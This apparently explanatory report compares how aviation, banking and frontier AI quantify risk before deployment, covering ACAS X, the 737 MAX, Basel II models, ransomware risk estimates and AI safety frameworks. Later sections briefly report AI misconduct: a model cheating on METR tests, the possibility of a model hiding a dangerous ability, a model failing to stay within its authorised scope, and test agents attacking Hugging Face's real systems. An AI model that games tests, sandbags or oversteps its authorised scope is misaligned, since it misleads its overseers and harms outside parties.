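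Aviation regulators require stricter development and checking of software whose errors could do more harm. They don't ask for a measured failure rate, because they don't consider estimates of software failure rates reliable enough. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is therefore not a precedent for measuring a learned component's failure rate to that level.

### A collision-avoidance system that passed

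Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems imminent, tells them to climb or descend. The current system, TCAS, follows rules that experts wrote. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of numbers that a computer optimised.

The main measure of such a system is its risk ratio:

chance of a near collision with the system / chance of a near collision without it

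Under the international limits given in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), the risk of collision with a collision avoidance system may be at most 0.18 times the risk without it when the other aircraft has no such system, and 0.04 times when it has one. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, cite simulations in which TCAS met both limits, reducing the risk by factors of about 8 and 62, or to about 0.13 and 0.02 times the risk without it.

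But TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and its rules interact, so even small changes are hard to assess. It also predicts other aircraft's paths by assuming that they keep a constant speed and direction. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS.

The designers of ACAS X started with a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how quickly pilots respond. They assigned a large cost to a collision and small costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. The computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each situation s and possible instruction a, it calculated

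C(s, a) = immediate cost + Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × C(s′, best instruction in s′)

where s′ is the situation a moment later. In flight, ACAS X averages these costs over the positions its sensors consider possible, and chooses the instruction with the lowest average.

Suppose the designers assign a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 1 to an alert, and an alert makes a collision ten times less likely. If the chance of a collision without an alert is 1 in 50,000, the expected penalty is 0.2 for staying silent and 1.02 for alerting, so the system stays silent. If the chance is 1 in 500, the expected penalty is 20 for staying silent and 3 for alerting, so the system alerts. By setting the penalties, the designers decide how much collision risk they will accept to avoid a needless alert.

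EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation for European air traffic management, compared the airliner version, ACAS Xa, with TCAS in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). It simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, or about 400 years of the world's jet traffic at today's level.

| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS |
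|---|---|
| Safety benefit if pilots follow instructions | 16 to 24 percent greater |
| Safety benefit if one pilot does not | About 47 percent greater |
| Instructions to pilots | About 60 percent fewer |
| Very close encounters that trigger an instruction | 85 percent, down from 97 percent |
| Two equipped aircraft between 5,000 and 13,500 feet | Slightly less effective |

The 60 percent reduction covers all instructions, not only false ones. But since safety improved overall, most of the eliminated instructions were presumably unnecessary. When ACAS Xa gave no instruction in a very close encounter, the aircraft were approaching each other very slowly, and the simulations found no resulting loss of safety. ACAS Xa also more often told pilots to manoeuvre without first giving them at least five seconds' warning of traffic.

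EUROCONTROL built its encounters from about 12 million hours of radar data, mainly from 2015 and 2016, and did not try to model future traffic. The simulated hours outnumber the observed ones by 2,500 to 1. The result also depends on how pilots behave. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that the usual models give pilots the same chance of responding in every encounter, and so can understate the collision risk where pilots are unlikely to respond. Running both systems through the same encounters removes some of these errors from the comparison, but not from the estimates of absolute risk.

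EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa and monitoring it in service. European law has allowed airliners to use it in place of TCAS since 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. Its crash record will take a long time to judge because mid-air collisions are so rare. Katz and colleagues report that jet airliners now have about one per 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every nine years worldwide. The rate has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, but radar, air traffic control and training improved over the same period, so the whole decline can't be attributed to TCAS.

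### The 737 MAX and the missing alarms

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used one sensor at a time. False readings activated it repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing's direct costs were around $20 billion.

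Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. That assumption made the permitted failure rate 10,000 times higher and meant that the rule against single failures with catastrophic effects did not apply. If such a failure happened once in 100,000 hours, as the "major" category allows, and one crew in 100 failed to recover, there would be a crash every 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures.

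The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the unwanted nose-down movement without simulating the other effects of a faulty sensor. The crews in the accidents also had a shaking control column and warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. A simulator test with all the alarms might have corrected Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond, but a more precise estimate of the sensor's failure rate would not have.

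After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of about 45 years. It told airlines to remind pilots of the recovery procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The estimate assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, but fewer than 400 were flying at the time. From those figures, we calculate only around a 1 percent chance of a second crash by March, when it happened, so the estimate was probably too low. Even that estimate implied a crash every three years on average, which might have justified grounding the aircraft at once. The FAA still had to decide how much risk was acceptable while it waited for the fix.

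### What German banks reported

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses instead of depositors. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. The main input was the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A lower probability reduced the capital requirement, so the bank could lend more.

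*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses data from 2008 to 2012 on business loans from the 45 German banks that chose this approach. The supervisor approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rule and others under the old one. The banks reported default probabilities for both groups, but these affected the capital requirement only under the new rule, so the loans under the old rule were an unusually good comparison group.

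| | Bank's estimate sets the capital requirement | Estimate has no effect on the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted defaults, average | 1.8 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Actual defaults, range over five years | 2.1 to 3.0 percent | 1.9 to 2.6 percent |
| Interest rate, average | 8.8 percent | 7.9 percent |

The banks underestimated defaults every year on loans where a low estimate saved them capital. For the other loans, their estimates were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. The higher interest rates on loans under the new rule suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier, although the inferred rates cover only a small part of the sample.

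Behn and colleagues also compared loans to the same firm in the same year, because the two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower. The reported default probability was 22 to 29 percent lower when it affected the lender's capital requirement.

The error was also largest where it saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, lowering a small default probability saves more capital than lowering a large one by the same amount. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the new rule into four equal groups by predicted risk.

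| Predicted risk | Actual defaults as a multiple of predicted | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan | Capital if based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The optimizer's curse would produce some of this pattern even if banks estimated honestly, but it cannot explain why banks with less capital reported lower probabilities for the same firm, or why the overall average was too low.

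Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. The banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks. The study shows that the rule left banks with a smaller cushion against losses than intended, but Behn and colleagues did not estimate how many bank failures or how much economic loss this might cause, or weigh that danger against the benefits of extra lending.

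### Why a firm's own figure tends to be too low

The banks underestimated defaults on loans made after the reform by about 0.8 to 1 percentage point more than defaults on earlier loans. They didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rule, and Behn and colleagues did not accuse them of fraud. A loan officer who has heard that a customer is in trouble might leave this out of the model's inputs, so the supervisor could approve a sound model and still receive figures that were too low.

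A small calculation of our own shows how the incentive works. Suppose a company gains k for each point by which it understates a risk, and that understating it by x points brings an expected penalty of cx²/2. Its profit from understatement is

kx − cx²/2

which is highest when x = k/c. The understatement grows with the reward k and shrinks as the penalty c becomes more severe or more likely. In this model, k is larger for banks short of capital, which fits the finding that their estimates were lower. For rare accidents, c is likely to be small, because years can pass before anyone discovers that the figure was wrong.

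A company can also bias a figure by choosing among honest estimates. If three analysts' estimates vary as widely as those for the ammonia store and the company reports the lowest, the reported risk will typically be about 3.6 times too low.

The nuclear industry had a similar interest after Three Mile Island. Bartel describes an industry study that began in 1981 and was meant to prevent new rules on severe accidents. By 1984 it had concluded that such accidents were extremely unlikely and much less dangerous to the public than earlier studies had calculated. The sponsors' motive is a good reason for someone else to check the calculation, though it doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

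Inaccurate models can do damage even without such an incentive. The Turner Review, a 2009 report on the financial crisis by the head of Britain's financial regulator, concluded that mathematical sophistication had ended up "not containing risk, but providing false assurance" that banks could ignore other warning signs, such as rapid growth in lending. Di Francesco and colleagues, who quote this passage, note that the models had not properly accounted for extreme events or for how risks depend on each other.

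Bank regulators still allow models but have since limited their use. British and American rules require people independent of a model's developers to test it. The later Basel III rules also set a floor on a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the basis of its capital requirement. Once the floor is fully phased in, a bank that uses its own models can't report a total below 72.5 percent of the figure given by the standard method. This makes the total less accurate for banks whose loans really are safe, but it limits how much other banks can gain from a low estimate.

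### How far the lessons carry to machine learning

| | Nuclear power | Collision avoidance | Bank loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who calculates the risk | Plant owner, with review by the regulator | Developers, with separate simulations by EUROCONTROL | Bank, with a model the supervisor has approved |
| Frequent evidence | Broken components and emergency shutdowns | Alerts and close encounters on radar | Thousands of defaults |
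| Speed of change | Plants run for decades | More than ten years to replace TCAS | New borrowers every year |

Bank supervisors had by far the most evidence to check the risk figures, yet the figures remained too low for five years. The banks had 51,332 loans under the new rule in 2008. About 924 of these would default at a rate of 1.8 percent, and about 1,078 would default at 2.1 percent, the lowest rate in the study. Plentiful data did not make up for letting the banks supply the estimates. The same conflict of interest arises when AI developers assess their own models. A separate laboratory could measure the weld software's miss rate on X-rays that the developer had never seen, which would be much cheaper than rebuilding a bank's estimates or a reactor's fault trees.

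Minor failures are still useful if someone uses them to correct the estimate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes an emergency pump found to have been broken for six months. Analysts set the pump's chance of working to zero and recalculate the risk of core damage. If that risk rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 per year, the fault added about a 1 in 4,400 chance of core damage over the six months. Users of the weld software could do something similar when a later inspection finds a missed crack, even if the weld never failed. This works best when engineers know how each part contributes to an accident, which they often don't for the internal parts of a neural network.

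Backup is also harder to achieve with machine learning than with pumps. Suppose two programs each miss 3 percent of cracks. If their errors are independent, both programs miss the same 0.09 percent of cracks. If the second program also misses half the cracks that the first one misses, perhaps because developers trained both on similar images, the shared misses rise to 1.5 percent, about 17 times as many. Testers can measure this overlap directly, but only for the kinds of image they have. Builders should test human backups too, because the hybrid strategy for welds assumes a perfect inspector, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly. Those tests should use the software's real reports, including its false alarms.

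ACAS X is the most encouraging precedent, but it is only partly like a learned system. Engineers can look up the score of every instruction in its table, and the task has only a handful of variables, such as relative altitude and rate of climb. Katz and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, is often brittle on the same task. An X-ray, by contrast, has thousands of pixels, and nobody has a model of all possible X-rays comparable to the radar-based model of aircraft encounters.

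Approval can also be slow. The FAA began supporting ACAS X around 2010, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that a US standards body accepted it in 2018. Europe allowed it in 2025. A company that updates its software every few months cannot wait that long for each version. But much of the work, such as collecting radar data and agreeing on measures of safety, doesn't have to be repeated for every update. A regulator of machine learning could likewise prepare the test cases and pass marks once and rerun the tests on each version. It would need to keep some of the cases secret and replace them regularly, because developers who knew them could tune their software to pass.

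## Frontier AI models, expert estimates and release decisions

A regulator can prepare test cases for weld inspection or collision avoidance because it knows the task in advance. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, have no fixed task. The same model can correct an essay, write accounting software or help a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

Risk management normally starts from a system's intended use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most AI risk standards address narrow systems and predate general-purpose ones. A frontier model's abilities also depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, so its developer would have to estimate the risk of combinations of prompts and tools that nobody has tried. According to the paper, most organisations don't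 systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Deliberate misuse also makes a measured failure rate less useful for an AI model than for weld inspection software, because criminals look for requests that get past the model's safeguards. If the safeguards stop 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

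Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that data on damage directly linked to AI is scarce and that some of the best evidence goes out of date quickly. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, applies only to the model tested, and developers soon replace it.

### Thresholds for ability instead of risk

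Most developers therefore rely on capability thresholds, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the cyberattack thresholds that companies had published by 2025. Several refer to "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Company | Ability that triggers safeguards |
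|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Finds and exploits zero-day flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
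| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their use, beyond what other public tools allow |
| Magic | Cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-day flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold |

Only Magic's threshold contains a number that an outsider could try to check. Jackson and colleagues complain that companies typically don't base their thresholds on specific accounts of who would attack whom, and how.

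A model's ability is also only one part of its risk. Suppose two models are equally good at finding flaws, but one is free to download and the other has safeguards that stop 99 percent of criminal users. Both are on the same side of the capability threshold, although the first could cause a hundred times as much harm.

### From a ransomware gang to an expected loss

Murray and colleagues propose estimating the risk itself, in six steps.

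1. Divide a field such as cybercrime into scenarios by attacker, target and method, and choose a representative few.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to the quantities.
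5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could pass the tests up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, many thousands of times, to get a range for the expected annual loss.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine scenarios. In one, gangs of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through software the firm hasn't updated, steal its data, encrypt its files, and demand a ransom.

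Each input involves a lot of judgement, for example the estimate of how many such gangs exist. The researchers started with 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from eight suppliers. They estimated that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40 percent of those attacked firms of this size, that 40 percent of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29 percent of those broke in through outdated software. This left about 10 gangs. If each of the four shares were too low by a factor of 1.5, the true number would be about 50, which is above the researchers' own range of 1 to 40.

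They put the number of attacks at 200 per gang per year, the chance of success at 6.4 percent and the damage at about $0.8 million. The baseline loss is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

We can partly check this against the crime records the study cites. They suggest 3 to 6 successful attacks a year per "affiliate", a term that can mean one person or a whole gang. The model implies about 13 a year per gang, which is at least twice the recorded rate if an affiliate is a gang, but less than half of it if an affiliate is one of a gang's ten members. The ammonia analysts had similar trouble with the term "catastrophic rupture".

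To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers ranked the tasks in two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For each quantity, the experts imagined an attacker whose model could do every task up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed and revised their answers.

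This scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers relied on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different security specialists. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with those of the human experts. The table gives the most likely values, and those in the last column come from the simulated experts.

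| Quantity | Without AI | With the best AI of autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 |
| Chance of breaking in | 60 percent | 66 percent |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50 percent | 61 percent |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70 percent | 76 percent |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65 percent | 70 percent |
| Chance of encrypting the files | 80 percent | 82 percent |
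| Chance that the victim pays | 30 percent | 34 percent |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 |
| Cost of recovery | $650,000 | $703,000 |

The experts didn't re-estimate the other six stages of an attack, because each already had at least an 85 percent chance of success without AI. None of the changes in the table is dramatic, but they multiply. Combining the last column in the same way as the baseline gives an expected loss of about $250 million a year, roughly two and a half times the baseline.

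### A range of two hundred to one

The simulation accounts for the uncertainty in every quantity at once. With the AI of autumn 2025, the expected annual loss had a 5th percentile of $8.8 million and a 95th percentile of $1.75 billion. The most likely value was $103 million, which is close to the baseline only by coincidence, because the baseline is a simple product of single estimates.

A risk threshold would be hard to apply to such a range. If the simulated values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, we calculate about a one-in-five chance that the expected loss is above $500 million, and the same chance that it is below $31 million. Their average would be roughly $450 million, more than four times the most likely value. With a limit of $200 million, a regulator would allow the model's release based on the most likely value but not based on the average. The average is the correct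 measure because risk is defined as an average over outcomes, but it depends heavily on the highest values, which are the least certain.

The true uncertainty is probably even wider. The human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts, sometimes more than ten times larger. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the stages of an attack, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 percent lower. Nobody knows which group is more accurate. Some human experts who disagreed strongly with their group also gave narrow ranges, which suggests overconfidence.

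In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But at least part of the apparent benefit comes from the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

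The study also assumes that criminals can use the model without restriction and that defenders don't improve, though the developer's safeguards and better defenses both matter for a release decision. The researchers suggest multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they omitted this factor because people can still get around the safeguards of even the most advanced models. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so the method probably underestimates risk where a few catastrophic attacks cause most of the harm.

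Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They think the numbers can help experts pinpoint where they disagree and help defenders set priorities, much as Apostolakis argued for reactor risk assessment. A little evidence suggests that experts can at least spot bad inputs. When the team falsified 3 of 12 probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, he objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, and noticing a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

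### Revising the estimate as evidence arrives

The proposal by Jackson and colleagues also relies on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend on which. The ransomware model is a simplified Bayesian network in which each stage depends only on the stage before it and on the AI model's test score. This is enough to calculate a total, but not to answer other questions, such as how success at one stage changes the chances at a much later one. Jackson and colleagues want a network that combines many kinds of evidence and changes as new evidence arrives. They illustrate it with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

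The updating works as follows, with invented numbers. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model would double the success of phishing messages. They run a trial that gives a positive result 80 percent of the time if the model has this ability and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. After a positive result, the chance that the model has the ability is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67 percent

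The expected success of phishing rises from 1.2 to 1.67 times today's level, and the network updates the estimated losses accordingly. But if the trial gave false positives 40 percent of the time, the same result would raise the chance only to 33 percent. Analysts therefore need to know how reliable each test is, but they often don't know this for new AI tests.

Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that developers know when they are getting close to one, but don't propose a definitive threshold. Their method would make it easier to revise an estimate like the one for ransomware, though estimates would still depend on expert judgement where no data exist.

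### Letting risk figures inform decisions

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend a compromise in which a developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. The developer would then use risk models to work out what level of ability would push the risk above that limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down. That level would become the capability threshold, which the developer would mainly rely on in day-to-day decisions.

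They argue that setting the risk limit first makes a developer less likely to decide that a risk is acceptable only after seeing which model it wants to release. It also helps the developer spend safety money consistently across different dangers and avoids fixing particular safeguards too early. They are cautious because AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, the same abilities have good and bad uses, and a strict limit rewards developers for low estimates, as the German banks' reports showed. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform but not determine decisions until the estimates become more reliable. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits.

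In the ransomware simulation, the estimated annual loss was $30 million to $2.9 billion for an AI model that could do all the Cybench and BountyBench tasks, compared with $8.8 million to $1.75 billion for the models of autumn 2025. These ranges overlap so much that a limit of, say, $300 million in annual losses would not determine where to set a capability threshold between the two levels of ability. A threshold derived this way would look exact but be as uncertain as the risk estimate behind it.

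Letting a developer weigh the risk estimate against other considerations also has a drawback, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer followed the estimate or ignored it.

### What the companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

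A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. The low marks in that area therefore reflect a lack of established methods as well as a lack of commitment. The scores cover what companies wrote rather than what they did. Most of the assessors worked at SaferAI, the organisation behind the six-step method, and the criteria were based on a proposal led by one of the assessors. It isn't surprising that they valued quantified risk highly.

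These policies are becoming more important legally. In California, a large developer must publish one and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. This could encourage developers to write vague policies, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to break.

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their own risk relative to their competitors' models, which could gradually lower standards across the industry. Amazon's cyber threshold similarly counts only the help a model adds to what other public tools already provide. Small increases in risk can accumulate this way, as they can when the FDA compares new devices with older ones. If each new model is allowed to add 10 percent to the existing risk, the total more than doubles after eight releases. A fixed baseline, such as the level of cybercrime before AI, would prevent this drift. Ziosi and colleagues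 warn more generally that some new safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management.

### When the test of ability fails

Capability thresholds avoid the problems of estimating harm, but they work only if testers can measure ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a time horizon of either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

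The higher figure is at least 24 times the lower one, so the model would cross a 40-hour threshold under one scoring rule but not the other. Running the same tests more often would not show which rule is right. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task honestly, or it may have found an easier way to score well. For a safety decision, the cheating could matter more than the time horizon, since a system that breaks the rules of a test may also break rules in use.

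METR has also said that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Test makers have to keep writing harder tasks as models improve, much as safer cars need more miles of testing. Stelling and colleagues mention that a model could deliberately hide a dangerous ability, which would make a low score falsely reassuring.

### Four decisions in 2026

Recent decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic show what developers do when tests raise concerns. These decisions are single cases, known mostly from the companies' own statements and news reports, so they can't show how often such decisions are right.

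In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Two days later, it released the model but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The capability threshold therefore affected the release without blocking it. Restricting one dangerous feature can keep most of a model's benefits, whereas blocking the release would lose them. But the threshold doesn't measure the remaining risk, which depends on how well the restrictions work.

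Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that test results can stop the release of a commercially valuable product. OpenAI reportedly made the decision because of how the model behaved, not because an estimated loss exceeded a set limit. Outsiders can't tell whether the decision prevented serious harm or held back a model that would have been safe enough.

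In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Two months earlier, Anthropic had received the highest score in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, so a good written policy did not guarantee that its commitments would last.

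One possible justification for the change is that pausing alone may prevent little harm. If a dangerous model would cause 10 units of harm, and a rival's model would cause 9 of them anyway, a developer that pauses alone prevents only 1. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody pauses, even though a joint pause would prevent all 10. Solving this problem would take an agreement between the developers or a rule that binds them all. A more precise risk estimate wouldn't solve it, because each developer could accept the estimate and still go ahead.

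The fourth decision, to interrupt training, followed an incident that no release decision could have prevented. In August, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of trial-and-error training on hold until the 28th, according to *Path to Astra*.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. During the test, the agents attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers and had no part in the test. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

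A release gate can prevent only the harm that occurs after release. This limit matters little for weld-inspection software, because missing cracks in a laboratory test hurts no one. But if a fifth of the expected harm from a frontier model came from training and testing, even a perfect release gate could prevent at most 80 percent of the total. A developer that calculates the value of information from a dangerous test should therefore subtract the damage the test might do, as well as the cost of staff and computers.

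One remedy is to set gates earlier. Koessler and colleagues count starting a large training run among the decisions to which a risk threshold could apply, and California's law requires developers' policies to cover models they use only internally. But before training there is no finished model to test, so the developer has to forecast what it will be able to do. The six-step method can help because experts can estimate the risk at levels of ability that no model has yet reached. However, all the attackers in the ransomware scenario are people. Murray and colleagues also intend the method to cover loss of control over AI systems, but they acknowledge that such scenarios have no baseline without AI to start from.

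## What quantification costs and how insurers use it

The evidence behind a risk figure costs money. To test weld-inspection software, a developer needs X-rays of defective welds and the right answer for each one. Di Francesco and colleagues assumed that a manual inspection costs £350. At that price, the 271 error-free test results needed to justify automation for welds that lack penetration would require about £95,000 of manual inspection. That covers one kind of defect, and a new X-ray machine might require another set of tests.

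Driving tests cost far more. If each test mile costs $1, a figure we chose for illustration, driving 300 million miles without a death would cost $300 million. A simulator reduces the mileage needed, but building it takes specialist engineers and checking it requires real driving data. Using an independent team adds the cost of its salaries and data, and some of this work may have to be repeated after a software update.

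Delaying deployment for testing also reduces the benefit. In the earlier example of 100 systems, the moderate gate reduced harm by 190 units compared with deploying nothing. If the systems would have been useful for ten years and testing takes up one of those years, the reduction falls to 171 units.

Some costs are not specific to one product. New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* recommends that the US spend $1.5 billion over five years on coordinated research into safety-critical AI that combines neural networks with explicit rules. It also recommends a working group on how to evaluate such AI. The $1.5 billion is an advocate's proposed research budget, not an estimate of testing costs.

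### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those with a safety role in cars, medical devices or machinery. ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments* lists what makers of these systems must have in place, including risk management, documentation, human oversight, cyber security and accuracy. A conformity assessment then checks the system against these requirements. The cost estimates below therefore cover more than measuring risk.

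A study for the European Commission, which had proposed the law, estimated compliance costs at 17 percent of total AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the Commission's assessment to calculate that the law would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, and €31 billion over five years. Large technology companies help fund the think tank's parent organisation, ITIF.

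The Center also said that a small business could expect to pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that co-wrote the Commission's study, objected that its own numbers were different. It had estimated that a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for design, testing and correcting faults) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. But the top of that range plus one year's maintenance is €401,400, so the two sides were using nearly the same figures.

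They disagreed mainly about who would pay. CEPS said that only a company with no quality system would bear the full cost. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out because they thought most companies making AI systems already had a quality system. That is plausible for an established maker of medical devices, but less so for a software company entering the field.

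The German AI Association, whose members would have to comply, later estimated the cost at €300,000 a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. More than €200,000 of this was for certification and the rest for staff. All these figures are forecasts. The high-risk rules were delayed in 2026 and will apply from December 2027 to standalone systems and from August 2028 to systems inside regulated products, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the American think tank CSIS.

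### Why small producers pay more

A company that sets up a quality system and maintains it for five years pays €550,000 to €687,000, by CEPS's figures. This adds €55 to €69 to the cost of each copy of its product if it sells 10,000 copies, but €27,500 to €34,350 if it sells only 20, to hospitals that treat a rare disease. In the second case, the company may abandon a product that would have helped patients.

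The 299 flawless trials needed to show a miss rate of at most 1 percent also cost the same whether the product will handle a hundred cases or a million. Large firms can then reuse their staff, simulators and procedures for the next product. A deployment gate can therefore protect established companies from competition, which gives them a reason to support an expensive one.

The usual reply is that scrutiny can be proportionate to the stakes. *AI Act*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, cites the Commission's conclusion that most small firms would be unaffected because the obligations apply only to high-risk uses. A small company whose software controls ventilators would still have to meet them.

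The 2026 changes to the Act also eased the requirements for smaller companies, but a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its product is. A faulty ventilator is just as dangerous to a patient if a company with ten employees made it. The severity of a potential failure and how often people will use the system are better measures of the stakes. A regulator could let a low-volume product into a few hospitals with less evidence, and require more before wider use. This would expose each patient to more uncertainty but limit how many patients are exposed. Public test data would also help, because small firms could share its cost.

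### How an insurance price works as a gate

A regulator's gate either admits a system or rejects it. An insurer can instead charge more for a riskier one.

1. The insurer estimates how often the system will fail and how much each failure will cost.
2. It multiplies the two and adds a margin for expenses, profit and uncertainty. The result is the premium.
3. If it can't make the estimate, or the largest possible loss is more than it could pay, it limits the cover or refuses it.
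4. The customer compares the premium with the benefit of using the system, and may choose a safer one or none.

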